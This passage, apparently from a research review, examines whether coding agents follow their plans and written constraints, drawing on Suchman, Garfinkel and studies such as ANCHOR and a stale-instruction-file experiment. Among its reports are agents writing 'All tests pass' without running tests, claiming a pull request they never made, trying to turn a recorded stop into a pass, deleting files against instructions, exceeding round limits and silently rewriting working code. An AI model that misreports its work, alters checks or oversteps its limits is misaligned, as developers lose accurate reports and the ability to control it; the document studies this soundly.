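OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives nearly the opposite advice on editing. It describes a planning document for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The project's AGENTS.md has an instruction to write such a plan for any complex feature, and PLANS.md explains how. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

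The plan must contain a progress section with checkboxes, logs of surprises and decisions, and a retrospective. In the photo project, the agent might discover that pictures from some phones come out sideways after resizing. It would record this under surprises, with the test output as evidence, then log its decision to correct the rotation before resizing, with the reason and the date. If that changes the remaining steps, it must revise them throughout the plan and add a note at the bottom explaining why.

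OpenAI's other main requirement is that somebody with no memory of earlier work must be able to resume it from the code and the plan alone. The agent therefore has to define its terms, repeat its assumptions, and split a half-finished task into what it has done and what remains.

OpenAI uses the language of the control view when it describes the purpose of all this as guiding the model "to implement precisely what a plan specifies". But the agent also has instructions to resolve ambiguities on its own and to revise the plan whenever it learns something, so it can only implement precisely what the plan contains at that moment. A match between the finished code and the finished plan is therefore weak evidence of how well the first version of the plan guided the work. To judge that, one has to compare successive versions of the file.

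Another OpenAI guide, *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, separates the plan from the record. The plan file is the source of truth, and a second file contains instructions to follow it one milestone at a time, run the checks after each, fix any failure immediately and avoid widening the scope. A third file serves as shared memory and audit log. This makes it easier to see afterwards whether the plan changed than in the combined document, where a reader has to pick the original intentions out of text that the agent has revised many times.

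### Moving the rules into code

The largest of these accounts, Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex, which produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes). Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often overnight.

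The team first put all its guidance into one big AGENTS.md file, which failed. The file took up space that the agent needed for the task and the code. When everything in it was marked as important, the agent could not tell what mattered most. It also went out of date quickly, and its accuracy was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. Active and completed plans stay in the repository with their logs of progress and decisions.

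Documents alone did not keep the code coherent, so the team turned many of its rules into programs. For instance, each part of the product has a fixed set of layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. A linter, a program that checks code against rules, rejects any other dependency, and its error message includes instructions for fixing the problem. This gets around the limits of the context window, because the rule does not have to stay in the window for six hours. The linter puts it there when the agent breaks it.

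Such rules leave many details unspecified. The team requires Codex to check the form of data when it enters a component, but not to use any particular software library. Lopopolo notes that the model seems to favor one called Zod, which nobody had specified. In Schmidt's terms, the requirement to check the data can work as a script, while the agent chooses the library.

People supplied much of what the documents did not. They chose priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and checked the results. When the agent got stuck, they worked out which tool or document was missing and had Codex add it. They also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they wrote down the principles they were following and gave most of the clean-up to background agents. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have needed, but he is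 assessing his own company's product and has no comparison project. He also warns that the results depend on heavy investment in this particular repository.

Stronger models may need fewer written rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old instruction was to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some users and for some very complex code. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

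If more detailed text controls an agent more closely, one would expect such a cut to do some damage. The evidence is limited, because the instructions were general ones for every job, not requirements for one feature, and the evaluations were Anthropic's own. The same article recommends giving the agent more precise references, such as a mock-up of a web page, a detailed test suite, or existing code to port. A developer who takes this advice moves the detail from prose rules into things the agent can run or copy.

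### Rebuilding an agent from 926 words

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents: The Specification Is the Program* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the boldest claim for the control view. It tests whether a coding agent can reproduce itself from a written specification. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent, covering its command line, tool loop and error handling. Monperrus gave this to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt "implement the spec in a single python file". The resulting program worked without manual edits. Given the same specification and prompt, that program produced a second working agent.

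He writes the procedure as a function F, which takes a specification s and an existing agent and returns a program that satisfies s:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

The model for this is the self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code. Monperrus concludes that developers should keep and review the specification, and that the code is disposable because they can regenerate it at any time.

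Nobody had to repair the specification between the two generations, which counts in favour of the control view. But the formula leaves out an important input, the language model. The program agent₀ doesn't contain one and instead sends text over a network to a model the user chooses. That model therefore supplied everything needed to turn 926 words into Python in both generations. Monperrus recognises this in his discussion of security, where he warns that a compromised model could silently affect every generated version and recommends fixing the model version and recording the full run.

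The two agents are also equivalent only in a weak sense. Compiler writers can compare two generations of a compiler bit by bit, whereas Monperrus checked by hand that both programs satisfied the specification. The programs may still differ in anything the specification leaves out, which he advises treating as intentionally undefined. Böckeler saw such differences when the same specification produced different code each time.

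The experiment includes an informal version of the test with a weak and a strong model. Monperrus reports that earlier or smaller models produced code that was invalid or behaved incorrectly. He gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown, but its direction favours the resource view. Recent models have also probably been trained on many programs of this kind, so they can fill in more of what the 926 words leave out than they could for an unfamiliar program.

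This job also did not test how a specification survives a long run, since the text was short and the output was a single file. Monperrus leaves open whether the method scales to specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. He takes some encouragement from Attractor, a StrongDM project published only as a specification of about 34,900 words. He also cites OpenAI's million-line codebase as one that could be regenerated from its documents, which goes beyond what Lopopolo claims. The OpenAI team continually cleans and refactors its code, and that effort would be largely wasted if the documents were enough to regenerate the code.

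### Changing software that already exists

A 2026 case by Abenhaim comes closer to ordinary industrial work, because the agent had to refactor a production codebase of 717,725 lines of TypeScript, that is, reorganise the code without changing what it does. The agent wrote a specification and refined it against the existing code in 14 cycles. The specification was then frozen, and the agent made the whole change in one go, followed by 17 cycles of verification against the frozen text. The process fixed 201 defects before a human ran the program, and no human reviewed the generated code. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, treat the case as the closest precedent for their own study of nine features built with human approval at each stage.

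The control view describes the second half of this work well. Once the specification was frozen, mismatches led to changes in the code, not the specification. This is strong evidence that a written document can serve as a fixed standard for a large change. However, the specification did not determine the code in a single pass, since verification still led to corrections.

In the first half, by contrast, the agent learned from the existing code what the specification had to contain, which took 14 rounds. Abdo and Brom give only a total of 201 defects from 31 audit passes, but 31 is the sum of 14 and 17, so some of the defects were presumably errors in the specification itself. The text could stay frozen because so much repair had come first. Refactoring also suits this method unusually well, because the agent can consult the old program whenever the text is unclear. The agent could therefore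 work out in advance how the tasks depended on one another, as Schmidt's scripts require, more thoroughly than anyone could for a product that does not exist yet.

The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, relied even more on existing code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in July 2026 that he had ported its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully.

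In a port, the agent can get many answers from the old program that a specification would otherwise have to supply. If the instructions do not cover empty files, the agent can read the old code or run it to see how it handles them. Any test that examines the program from outside can also run on both versions, and a difference in the results shows where the new one is wrong. Anthropic counts the old program and its tests as specification, and in a loose sense they are. In Suchman's terms, however, they are part of the situation rather than a plan, and the agent keeps going back to them to find out what to do. The port's line count and the number of days it took are impressive evidence of what agents can do with a precise standard to work towards, but very weak evidence that a written plan controlled the work.

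### Research agents

A research agent usually has no old program to copy. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives its agent instructions in a Markdown file called program.md. Such a file can set a fairly strict procedure in which the agent repeatedly changes something, runs the experiment, compares the score with the previous best, and keeps or discards the change. It cannot list the successful changes beforehand, because the purpose of the research is to find them, so the direction of the work depends on the results.

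Anthropic's guidance makes a similar distinction between research and software. For research, it recommends clear success criteria, several competing hypotheses, and a notes file that the agent updates as evidence comes in. For long coding jobs, it recommends writing the tests before the work starts and warning the agent that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Rewriting tests to suit the results would be cheating, but good research requires an agent to revise its hypotheses.

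Checking the result is also harder. When Claude evaluated the music program, it could find a button that recorded nothing, but it cannot hear, so its feedback on musical taste was less useful. Much research depends on judgements that are equally hard to turn into a test, such as whether an experiment addresses the question and whether its result is interesting.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did the engineering but the original authors rejected the results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, but they show that an agent can build everything a study needs and still not produce an answer that the people who posed the question will accept. An agent can check whether its code runs and repair it until it does, but the original authors' standards were much harder to put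 in a file for the agent to consult.

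## Whether agents carry out the steps they planned

The harnesses in the previous section keep a plan where the agent can find it, but they do not ensure that the agent follows it. In September 2026, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published a comparison of agents' plans with their actions, covering 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They designed it to test Suchman's claim that plans do not control action.

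### Three records of a session

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings from developers who used coding agents on their own projects. They are better evidence about ordinary work than a benchmark, although 83 percent come from a single harness, Claude Code.

A session can leave three records. The stated plan is what the agent writes that it will do, in prose or in a task list, which some harnesses provide. The executed log is the series of tool calls, which the harness records itself. The final report is the agent's last message to the user. In the photo project, the agent might write, "I'll read the upload handler, add the size check and run the tests." The log could then hold forty searches, edits and commands, and the report might be two sentences about refused uploads and passing tests.

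The plan here is the agent's own, not the developer's specification, so an agent could follow its plan exactly and still ignore a requirement that is missing from the plan.

Prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted each record into a sequence of six action types:

- read: inspect files or search them
- write: create or edit files
- execute: run commands, tests or builds
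- network: fetch something from a remote source
- orchestrate: manage the task list or other agents
- other

The tool name and command determined the type of each log entry. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the separate intentions and claims from the plan and the report, and rules then assigned each one a type based on its wording. The plan for the photo handler, for example, became read, write, execute.

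### Divergence and the repair index

Both of the main measures use the longest common subsequence, or LCS. This is the longest series of items that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring anything in between. For a plan P and a log L, divergence is

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|

where |P| is the number of planned steps. Divergence is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none does. Unplanned actions do not increase it, so an agent that reads twenty extra files before a planned edit has not diverged.

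The repair index compares the report R with the other two records:

Rep = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

It is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. For example, take these three sequences:

- P = read, write, execute, network
- L = read, read, write, write, execute
- R = write, execute, network

The plan and the log share read, write and execute in that order, which is three of the four planned steps, so Div = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. All three items in the report appear in the plan in order, but only write and execute appear in the log, so Rep = 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. The agent planned to fetch something from the network, never did so, and reported it anyway. Suchman argued that people make action look planned in how they describe it afterwards, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take a positive repair index as a sign of the same thing in a text.

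### What the sessions contain

Only 2,646 of the sessions had both a log and a plan that the model could extract, and 2,327 also had a usable report. In these sessions, agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. Mean divergence was higher, at 0.357, presumably because it also counts steps that agents took out of order. Agents followed the plan completely in some sessions and not at all in others.

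Divergence had no detectable link with whether the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The odds ratio was 1.00 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 1.35), where 1 means that the odds of later correction do not change with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that "Divergence was not deviance". If that is right, it is strong evidence for the resource view.

About 87 percent of the executed actions had no counterpart in any plan, but this is weak evidence for Suchman. The median plan had six steps while the median log had 59 actions, and a single planned step such as "read the config" may take ten searches. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore do not treat the figure as a measure of improvisation.

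The final reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions. This figure also depends heavily on the length of the report, because the median report made four claims and the scoring matches each claim to at most one action. Even a completely honest report with four claims could cover only four actions out of 59, or about 7 percent. A summary doesn't need to list every file search, so the low percentage isn't itself a fault, but it does mean that a developer who reads only the report can't tell whether the agent followed its plan.

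The repair index had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7 percent of sessions. It rose with divergence from the plan (regression slope b = 0.771), so a session that carried out none of its plan would have an index about 0.77 higher than one that followed its plan exactly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as conditional reconstruction, in which an agent's report matches the log when the agent kept to its plan and shifts towards the plan when it did not.

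### How well the correction result holds up

Sorting actions into only six types can hide departures from a plan. Suppose an agent plans to edit the upload handler, run the tests and edit the permission check, but instead edits the handler, runs a code formatter and edits the README. Both sequences are write, execute, write, so the divergence is zero even though the agent dropped two of its three planned steps. A log of 59 actions will also contain most short sequences of such broad types, so agents probably depart from their plans more than the mean divergence suggests.

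The measure can also overcount abandoned steps. When the researchers checked 50 passages by hand, 33 of the 171 steps that the model had extracted were not in the text. If an agent doesn't take one of these steps, the measure can count it as abandoned even though the agent never planned it.

It is also unclear which text should count as the plan. An agent typically writes its task list early, in terms of the user's request, and its prose plans later, about the next few steps in the code. In the 535 sessions with both, the two agreed only weakly (an F1 score of 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled them, so "Let me run the tests", written just before the agent runs the tests, counts as a plan just as a task list written two hours earlier does. The task list is much closer to the task files that developers rely on, and divergence measured against task lists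 alone might be quite different.

The main weakness is the use of later edits to measure code quality. Developers also rewrite good code when they change their minds, and leave bad code alone when they haven't noticed the problem. That much noise tends to hide any real connection between departures from the plan and quality. The interval also includes odds of correction about a third higher in sessions that diverge more. No one compared runs of the same task, so the departures may have occurred mostly in easy tasks. The result is compatible with harmless departures but does not establish that they are harmless.

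### Why the repair index may rise by itself

The slope of the repair index has a more basic problem, because the definitions of the two measures partly force them to rise together.

Let d be the number of planned steps that are left out of the longest match between plan and log, so that d = |P| × Div. If we delete those d steps from the plan, everything that remains appears in the log in order. Now take the longest match between the report and the plan. At most d of its items are deleted steps, and the rest must appear in the log in order too. So LCS(R, L) is at least LCS(R, P) − d, and dividing by the length of the report gives

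Rep ≤ |P| × Div/|R|

The repair index therefore cannot be positive when divergence is zero, whatever the agent writes in its report. The index's maximum rises with divergence. In the worked example it is 4 × 0.25/3 = 1/3, which is the value we found. With six planned steps and four claims, the typical numbers in these sessions, the maximum is 1.5 times the divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's finding that reports do not lean towards the plan in sessions that followed it is thus partly a consequence of their formula.

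Both measures also depend on the log, which can create a slope between them even if reports have nothing to do with plans. For example, the plan might be "read, write, execute" and the report "write, execute", which could have come from a different project. If the log contains all three steps in order, divergence and the repair index are both 0. If the log contains only reads, divergence is 2/3 and the repair index is 1.

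When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of all three sequences, the slope fell only slightly, to 0.731. But adding the lengths to a regression does not remove the ceiling or account for how varied the log is.

A null model would show how much of the slope is arithmetic. It would replace each session's report with the report from another session, preferably one of the same length and from the same harness, then recompute the index and refit the regression. Repeating this a few thousand times would give the range of slopes that arise when a report cannot contain any trace of the plan it is paired with. If these slopes cluster around 0.77, the published slope is no evidence of reconstruction. If they are much lower, the difference needs explaining.

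Even if the slope disappeared, some reports would still differ from the log. A report that lists only actions from the log, in the order they happened, can never have a positive repair index, so the reports in the 38.7 percent of sessions with a positive index must have changed the order or described something the log lacks. Changing the order to put the most important change first is harmless. But the researchers also found the claim "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them, and a claim to have created a pull request where the agent had only inspected a run of the project's automated checks and read some workflow files. They can't say how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check claims found 67 percent of a sample supported by the log, while a person checking the same claims by hand found 36 percent.

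### Runs scored against a declared plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, used a stricter criterion on tasks with known outcomes. They tested three lightweight open models on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Each model first wrote a plan, then received it as text in an ordinary tool loop that did not enforce it.

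A program checked whether the agent's actions included every checkable step of the plan in the planned order, allowing other actions in between. It matched steps to particular actions rather than to six broad types. A run failed if even one step was missing.

Outside WebArena, fewer than half of the runs followed the whole plan in order. The share ranged from 12 to 25 percent on the software bugs, depending on the model, from 22 to 27 percent on the household tasks, and from 28 to 45 percent on Mind2Web. On WebArena, it ranged from 42 to 68 percent.

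In the household tasks, agents carried out every step of 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, depending on the model. Some of this decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If every step had the same chance of being carried out, DeepSeek-V4's result for the shorter plans would predict about 23 percent for the longer ones, close to the 21 percent observed. For Gemma-4, the same calculation predicts about 36 percent, but the observed figure was 5 percent. So for at least one model, the number of steps doesn't fully explain the decline.

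The check isn't very reliable. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was only 0.35 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.31 and 0.34. This makes the exact percentages doubtful. The disagreement also fits Suchman's argument that plans are vague, since two people who had the plan and the full list of actions often disagreed about whether the agent had carried out the plan.

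Adding a plan to the ordinary loop changed the success rate by less than five percentage points in all twelve pairings of model and benchmark, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. In the household tasks, a language model's ratings of plan quality had almost no correlation with success. These results suggest that plans did not control these agents, because if they had, having a plan should have made a clear difference to success and better plans should have led to better results.

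### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also tested holding the agent to its plan, the experiment the two views disagree about most. They wrote separate programs for different kinds of planning, and in each one the plan determines what the model has to work on next. In their headline result, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48 to 92 percent.

This result supports the control view less clearly than it appears to, because the program behind it writes several plans, carries out each, and keeps the most promising attempt. Part of the gain comes from having more than one try. When the ordinary loop also got three tries and a judge to choose among them, the gap on the household tasks shrank to between 12 and 38 points, depending on the model, which is still substantial. The software in this case enforces a strategy of trying alternatives, and no single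 list of steps determines the result.

A program that makes one complete plan and follows it without revision is a fairer test of the control view. The table compares its success rate (%) with those of the ordinary loop and a program that can revise the rest of its plan after each step.

| Benchmark and model | Plan given as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan enforced but open to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
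| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| WebArena, Gemma-4 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

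Enforcing a fixed plan helped Gemma-4 enormously on the household tasks and roughly doubled its success on software bugs. DeepSeek-V4, which did better than Gemma-4 in the ordinary loop on all three benchmarks, gained little on the bugs and lost ten points on WebArena. One plausible reason for the loss is that a website often looks different from what the planner assumed, and a program that isn't allowed to revise its plan cannot respond. But in the puzzles of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the description contained everything the model needed, and complete plans did better than acting one step at a time.

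The results for revision are just as mixed. Revision helped every model in the household tasks, but two of the three did better on the software bugs when they could not revise. The averages are consistent with the resource view's prediction that holding an agent to the text would prevent some failures and cause others. The results support the control view to a lesser extent, because software that keeps a weak model to its plan can make it much more capable. The programs also differ in their prompts and in how often they call the model, so enforcement does not account for every difference in the table.

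Oota and colleagues also had the models choose a kind of planning for each task. When they shuffled those choices among the tasks 5,000 times, the original choices fitted the individual tasks no better than the shuffled ones. The repair index still needs the same type of check.

### Dropped steps and broken constraints

Dropping a step is different from breaking a constraint, although both have so far counted as departures in the same way. A step is a means of reaching a goal, while a constraint limits which means or results are acceptable.

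In the photo project, one task is to resize each photo and then store it. An agent might leave out the separate resizing step after finding that the storage service can resize images. This does no harm if the stored photos are the right size. The project also has a constraint that only the uploader may delete a photo. An agent that finds this rule inconvenient and lets every member delete photos fails to meet the developer's goal, because the rule was part of that goal.

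Suchman's view of plans as resources justifies departing from planned steps to serve their purpose, but not disregarding a requirement. Her canoeist can abandon the planned route because its purpose was to get down the river safely. Nothing in her argument implies that people who consult a plan may disregard what others have required of them. Practitioners who complain of implementation drift may mean either kind of departure, and the two call for different responses.

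The wording of an instruction does not always show whether it is a step or a constraint. "Reproduce the bug before you fix it" reads like a step, but the order is itself a constraint, as it is in a pilot's checklist. If the agent skips the reproduction, the developer loses the evidence that the fix cured this particular bug, even if the code turns out to be right.

### How often agents keep constraints

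In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents followed constraints separately from whether they completed the task. The benchmark has 358 tasks from real software projects. Each task includes instructions like those developers give, such as to change files only in one folder, add a test before reporting completion, or list the commands the agent ran. Rules and a language model check both the final code and the agent's log.

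The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1 percent of the individual constraints. It solved 43.6 percent of the tasks but met every item on the checklist in only 19.0 percent. In at least roughly a quarter of all tasks, therefore, it produced working code but left at least one item unmet, which a developer who looked only at the tests would have missed.

The 19.0 percent figure makes compliance look worse than it is. A task has nearly ten checklist items on average, so if every item had the same independent chance of success, only about 3 percent of tasks would be fully compliant. The actual rate is higher, so failures must cluster in some tasks, although shorter checklists also raise it. The strict score also counts some correct behaviour as failure. Some instructions are designed to conflict and come with a rule about which has priority. An agent that follows this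 rule passes the item about priority but fails the item for the lower-priority instruction, so the whole task counts as non-compliant.

Agents had the most trouble doing things in order. They satisfied 46.7 percent of the instructions to do one thing and then another, compared with 58.1 percent of those that only required two things together. They were also much better at obeying restrictions than at following procedures, meeting about two thirds of the limits on which files to change but only 41 percent of the requirements about reporting. This ranking is somewhat uncertain, because the language model's judgments of the runs matched human engineers' judgments least on order and priority.

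These failures count against the idea that a written instruction determines what the agent does, but they do not support the resource view either. Zhu and colleagues had a language model label the apparent causes of the failures, and it attributed the largest share, 38.2 percent, to the agent apparently not noticing a constraint. These labels are guesses made after the fact. If they are roughly right, many of the failures were oversights, and an agent that overlooks an instruction has not consulted it as a resource.

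The harness also matters a great deal. Given the same tasks and instructions, GPT-5.4-Mini met 58.5 percent of all checklist items in the OpenCode harness and 30.8 percent in Cline. How closely a given model follows its instructions therefore depends on the prompts, tools and workflow that the harness provides.

The benchmark does not measure how many constraints an agent would have met without reading them. Many agents would not add a new library to fix a small bug even if nobody forbade it. Abdo and Brom describe an experiment by Qu and colleagues that compared runs with and without a written constraint. In 76 pairs of harmless tasks, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1 percent of the runs. Written constraints can therefore have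 a strong effect, at least when they are short, explicit and close to the end of the prompt.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit in code

A constraint can also be part of the program that runs the agent. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, compared the two arrangements while translating a large particle physics program from Fortran to C++. In both, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The writing agent could make at most 30 calls to the language model per turn.

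In the first arrangement, Claude Code ran the loop, and only the prompt limited the number of rounds per turn. The writing agent frequently exceeded that limit, and one turn reached 67 rounds. In the second, a program called CodeScribe counted the rounds and ended the turn at the limit, so no turn exceeded it.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of enforcement, because CodeScribe also shows the model the current round and the remaining budget before every call. An agent without such a counter has to keep track from its own history, so some of the overruns may have been counting mistakes. Adding only the counter to the first arrangement would show how much of the difference is due to enforcement.

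The extra rounds did not spoil the translation. With Opus 5, the two Claude Code loops completed 15 and 13 files, and the three CodeScribe loops completed 15, 14 and 12. But the Claude Code loops cost between $1.18 and $1.88 per file, compared with about $1 for CodeScribe. A limit on rounds is meant to control cost, and the agent failed by that standard.

CodeScribe's limits left the agent free to choose how to work within them. In one run, the agent tried to filter a table with a chain of shell commands, which CodeScribe blocked. It then did the same job with a short script in Python, which was a permitted tool. The block stayed in force, and nobody had planned the workaround in advance. The control view describes the rule well, while the resource view describes the agent's switch to Python.

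Abdo and Brom studied a workflow in which nearly all the rules were instructions to the model. They call this "enforcement by persuasion", a term from another agent framework, Consort. The agents that wrote the files mostly respected their boundaries, and only one left an undeclared change in the project folder. The coordinating agent followed its instructions less reliably. It was told to compare the folder with the list of permitted changes after each block of tasks and to stop if anything did not match. It recorded a mismatch in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11.

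Several of those decisions to continue were probably sensible. Six of the 11 mismatches came from a program that was synchronising the folder with cloud storage, and a person might well have ignored them too. But the same agent once tried to change a recorded stop into a pass, and it deleted files despite instructions not to undo changes on its own. It could decide when its own rules applied, and according to Abdo and Brom it mostly chose to continue. They suggest moving the check and the stop into software that the model cannot override, but they have not yet tested this.

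## How agents interpret instructions that do not fit the case

An agent can drop a step or overlook a constraint, but it can also follow an instruction that doesn't suit the task. Suchman's view of what people do when instructions don't fit draws heavily on the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Don Zimmerman. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised a closely related problem about rules in general.

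### The unstated part of a rule

Suchman made the connection before the copier study, in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), the paper about the accounting clerks whom Schmidt later discussed. The paper lists a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers, and none of the steps covers a missing invoice page. One clerk worked out what the missing page contained because the tax on the second page did not match the one item listed there. Suchman held that the gap between a procedure and the work of carrying it out is a special case of how any rule relates to the situations in which it is used. She called trying to close the gap with more complete procedures "an endless task".

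Garfinkel argued that every rule carries an unstated "et cetera". In the photo project, the rule "Only the uploader can delete a photo" doesn't mention what happens if the uploader dies or a court orders the site to remove the picture. If an administrator deleted the photo in such a case, most people would say that this didn't break the rule because the rule was never meant for such cases, although nobody had written that down.

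*What is ethnomethodology?* (Garfinkel, 1967) gives the example of a historian's generalisation about eighteenth-century naval tactics. The generalisation holds only given the state of ships' guns at the time, and a historian who wanted to state all its conditions would have to describe much else typical of the period. The paper also describes students who filled in a standard form from the patient records of a psychiatric clinic. They had coding instructions, but they relied on what they already knew about how the clinic worked to decide whether an entry fitted a category. This was awkward because the forms were supposed to show how the clinic worked.

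*Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On* (Burns, 2025) recounts the sociologist Harvey Sacks's observation that one can always add to a description, so a reader can treat any description as nearly complete or far from it. If he was right, a specification has no natural stopping point.

Zimmerman studied people who apply rules in their work. *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency* (1969) describes an office where staff had to establish that applicants were eligible before anyone could help them. *The Practicalities of Rule Use* (1970) is about receptionists who assigned applicants to caseworkers in strict order. Once, when a caseworker was running late, keeping to the order would have delayed a waiting applicant. The receptionist suspended the rule and regarded this as a reasonable way to apply it. The rule existed to get people seen in an orderly way, and following it to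 the letter would have worked against that. Schmidt's forklift driver, with the kanban card in his back pocket, reasoned in much the same way.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and believes he is still doing the same thing. The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. The words of the rule do not determine how to apply it, because almost any continuation agrees with them under some interpretation.

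Wittgenstein still saw a use for rules. Teachers and pupils usually agree about what comes after 1,000, because training and shared practice lead them to continue the series in the same way without interpreting anything. Garfinkel found this unsatisfying. In a taped conversation with Sacks from the early 1960s, which Burns quotes, he complained that Wittgenstein never laid out what counts as a "language game", so the idea had an et cetera of its own. Garfinkel wanted to know how people settle the matter on each actual occasion.

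Both approaches are useful for studying agents. A language model's training may determine how it applies an instruction before any particular case arises. Researchers can also run the same instruction on the same case as often as they like to see what the agent does.

### Forty projects with an outdated instruction file

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) wrote 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. In every project, the code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the file might require print, which displays a message, while all the existing modules used logging, which labels messages by importance and can store them.

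Adding the feature meant making four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds, including how to store amounts of money and how to report errors. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, in some projects the file prescribed logging and the code used print, while in others the reverse was true. A model's general preference for logging therefore could not favour the file or the code overall. The feature requests did not mention conventions.

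Two agents worked without supervision: Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent ran every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four runs added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence told the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

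In the 160 runs without the sentence, the two agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent). The table shows how the agents differed.

| Result | Claude Code, without sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, without sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
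| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always reported the conflict, but when it did, 86.2 percent of its choices still matched the file. One reply listed existing modules that "still use" logging and other conventions and "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

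Codex CLI rewrote existing modules to match the instruction file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the agent replaced a type called Column with plain text constants, as the instruction file required, and the tests could no longer find Column. Only two of Codex CLI's 80 replies mentioned the conflict between the instruction file and the code, so a developer who relied on the replies would seldom have learned of it.

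### Control by the text, and what it led to

These results are among the best evidence for the control view. The agents could read the code but mostly followed the text. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, with the same projects, requests and outdated files. In the comparisons of planned and executed steps, by contrast, adding a plan hardly changed how often agents succeeded. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents often missed written constraints. The conventions here were probably easier to follow because each concerned a single choice that the agent had to make anyway, while many of the constraints in their benchmark concerned the order of work or what to report.

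These results also resemble the failure Suchman described. The copier's help system kept to a job specification that no longer matched what its users were doing, and Codex CLI kept to an instruction file until working code broke. In the table of predictions, an agent that follows the text despite the facts would fit both the control view, as a description of agents, and Suchman's critique, as a warning about them.

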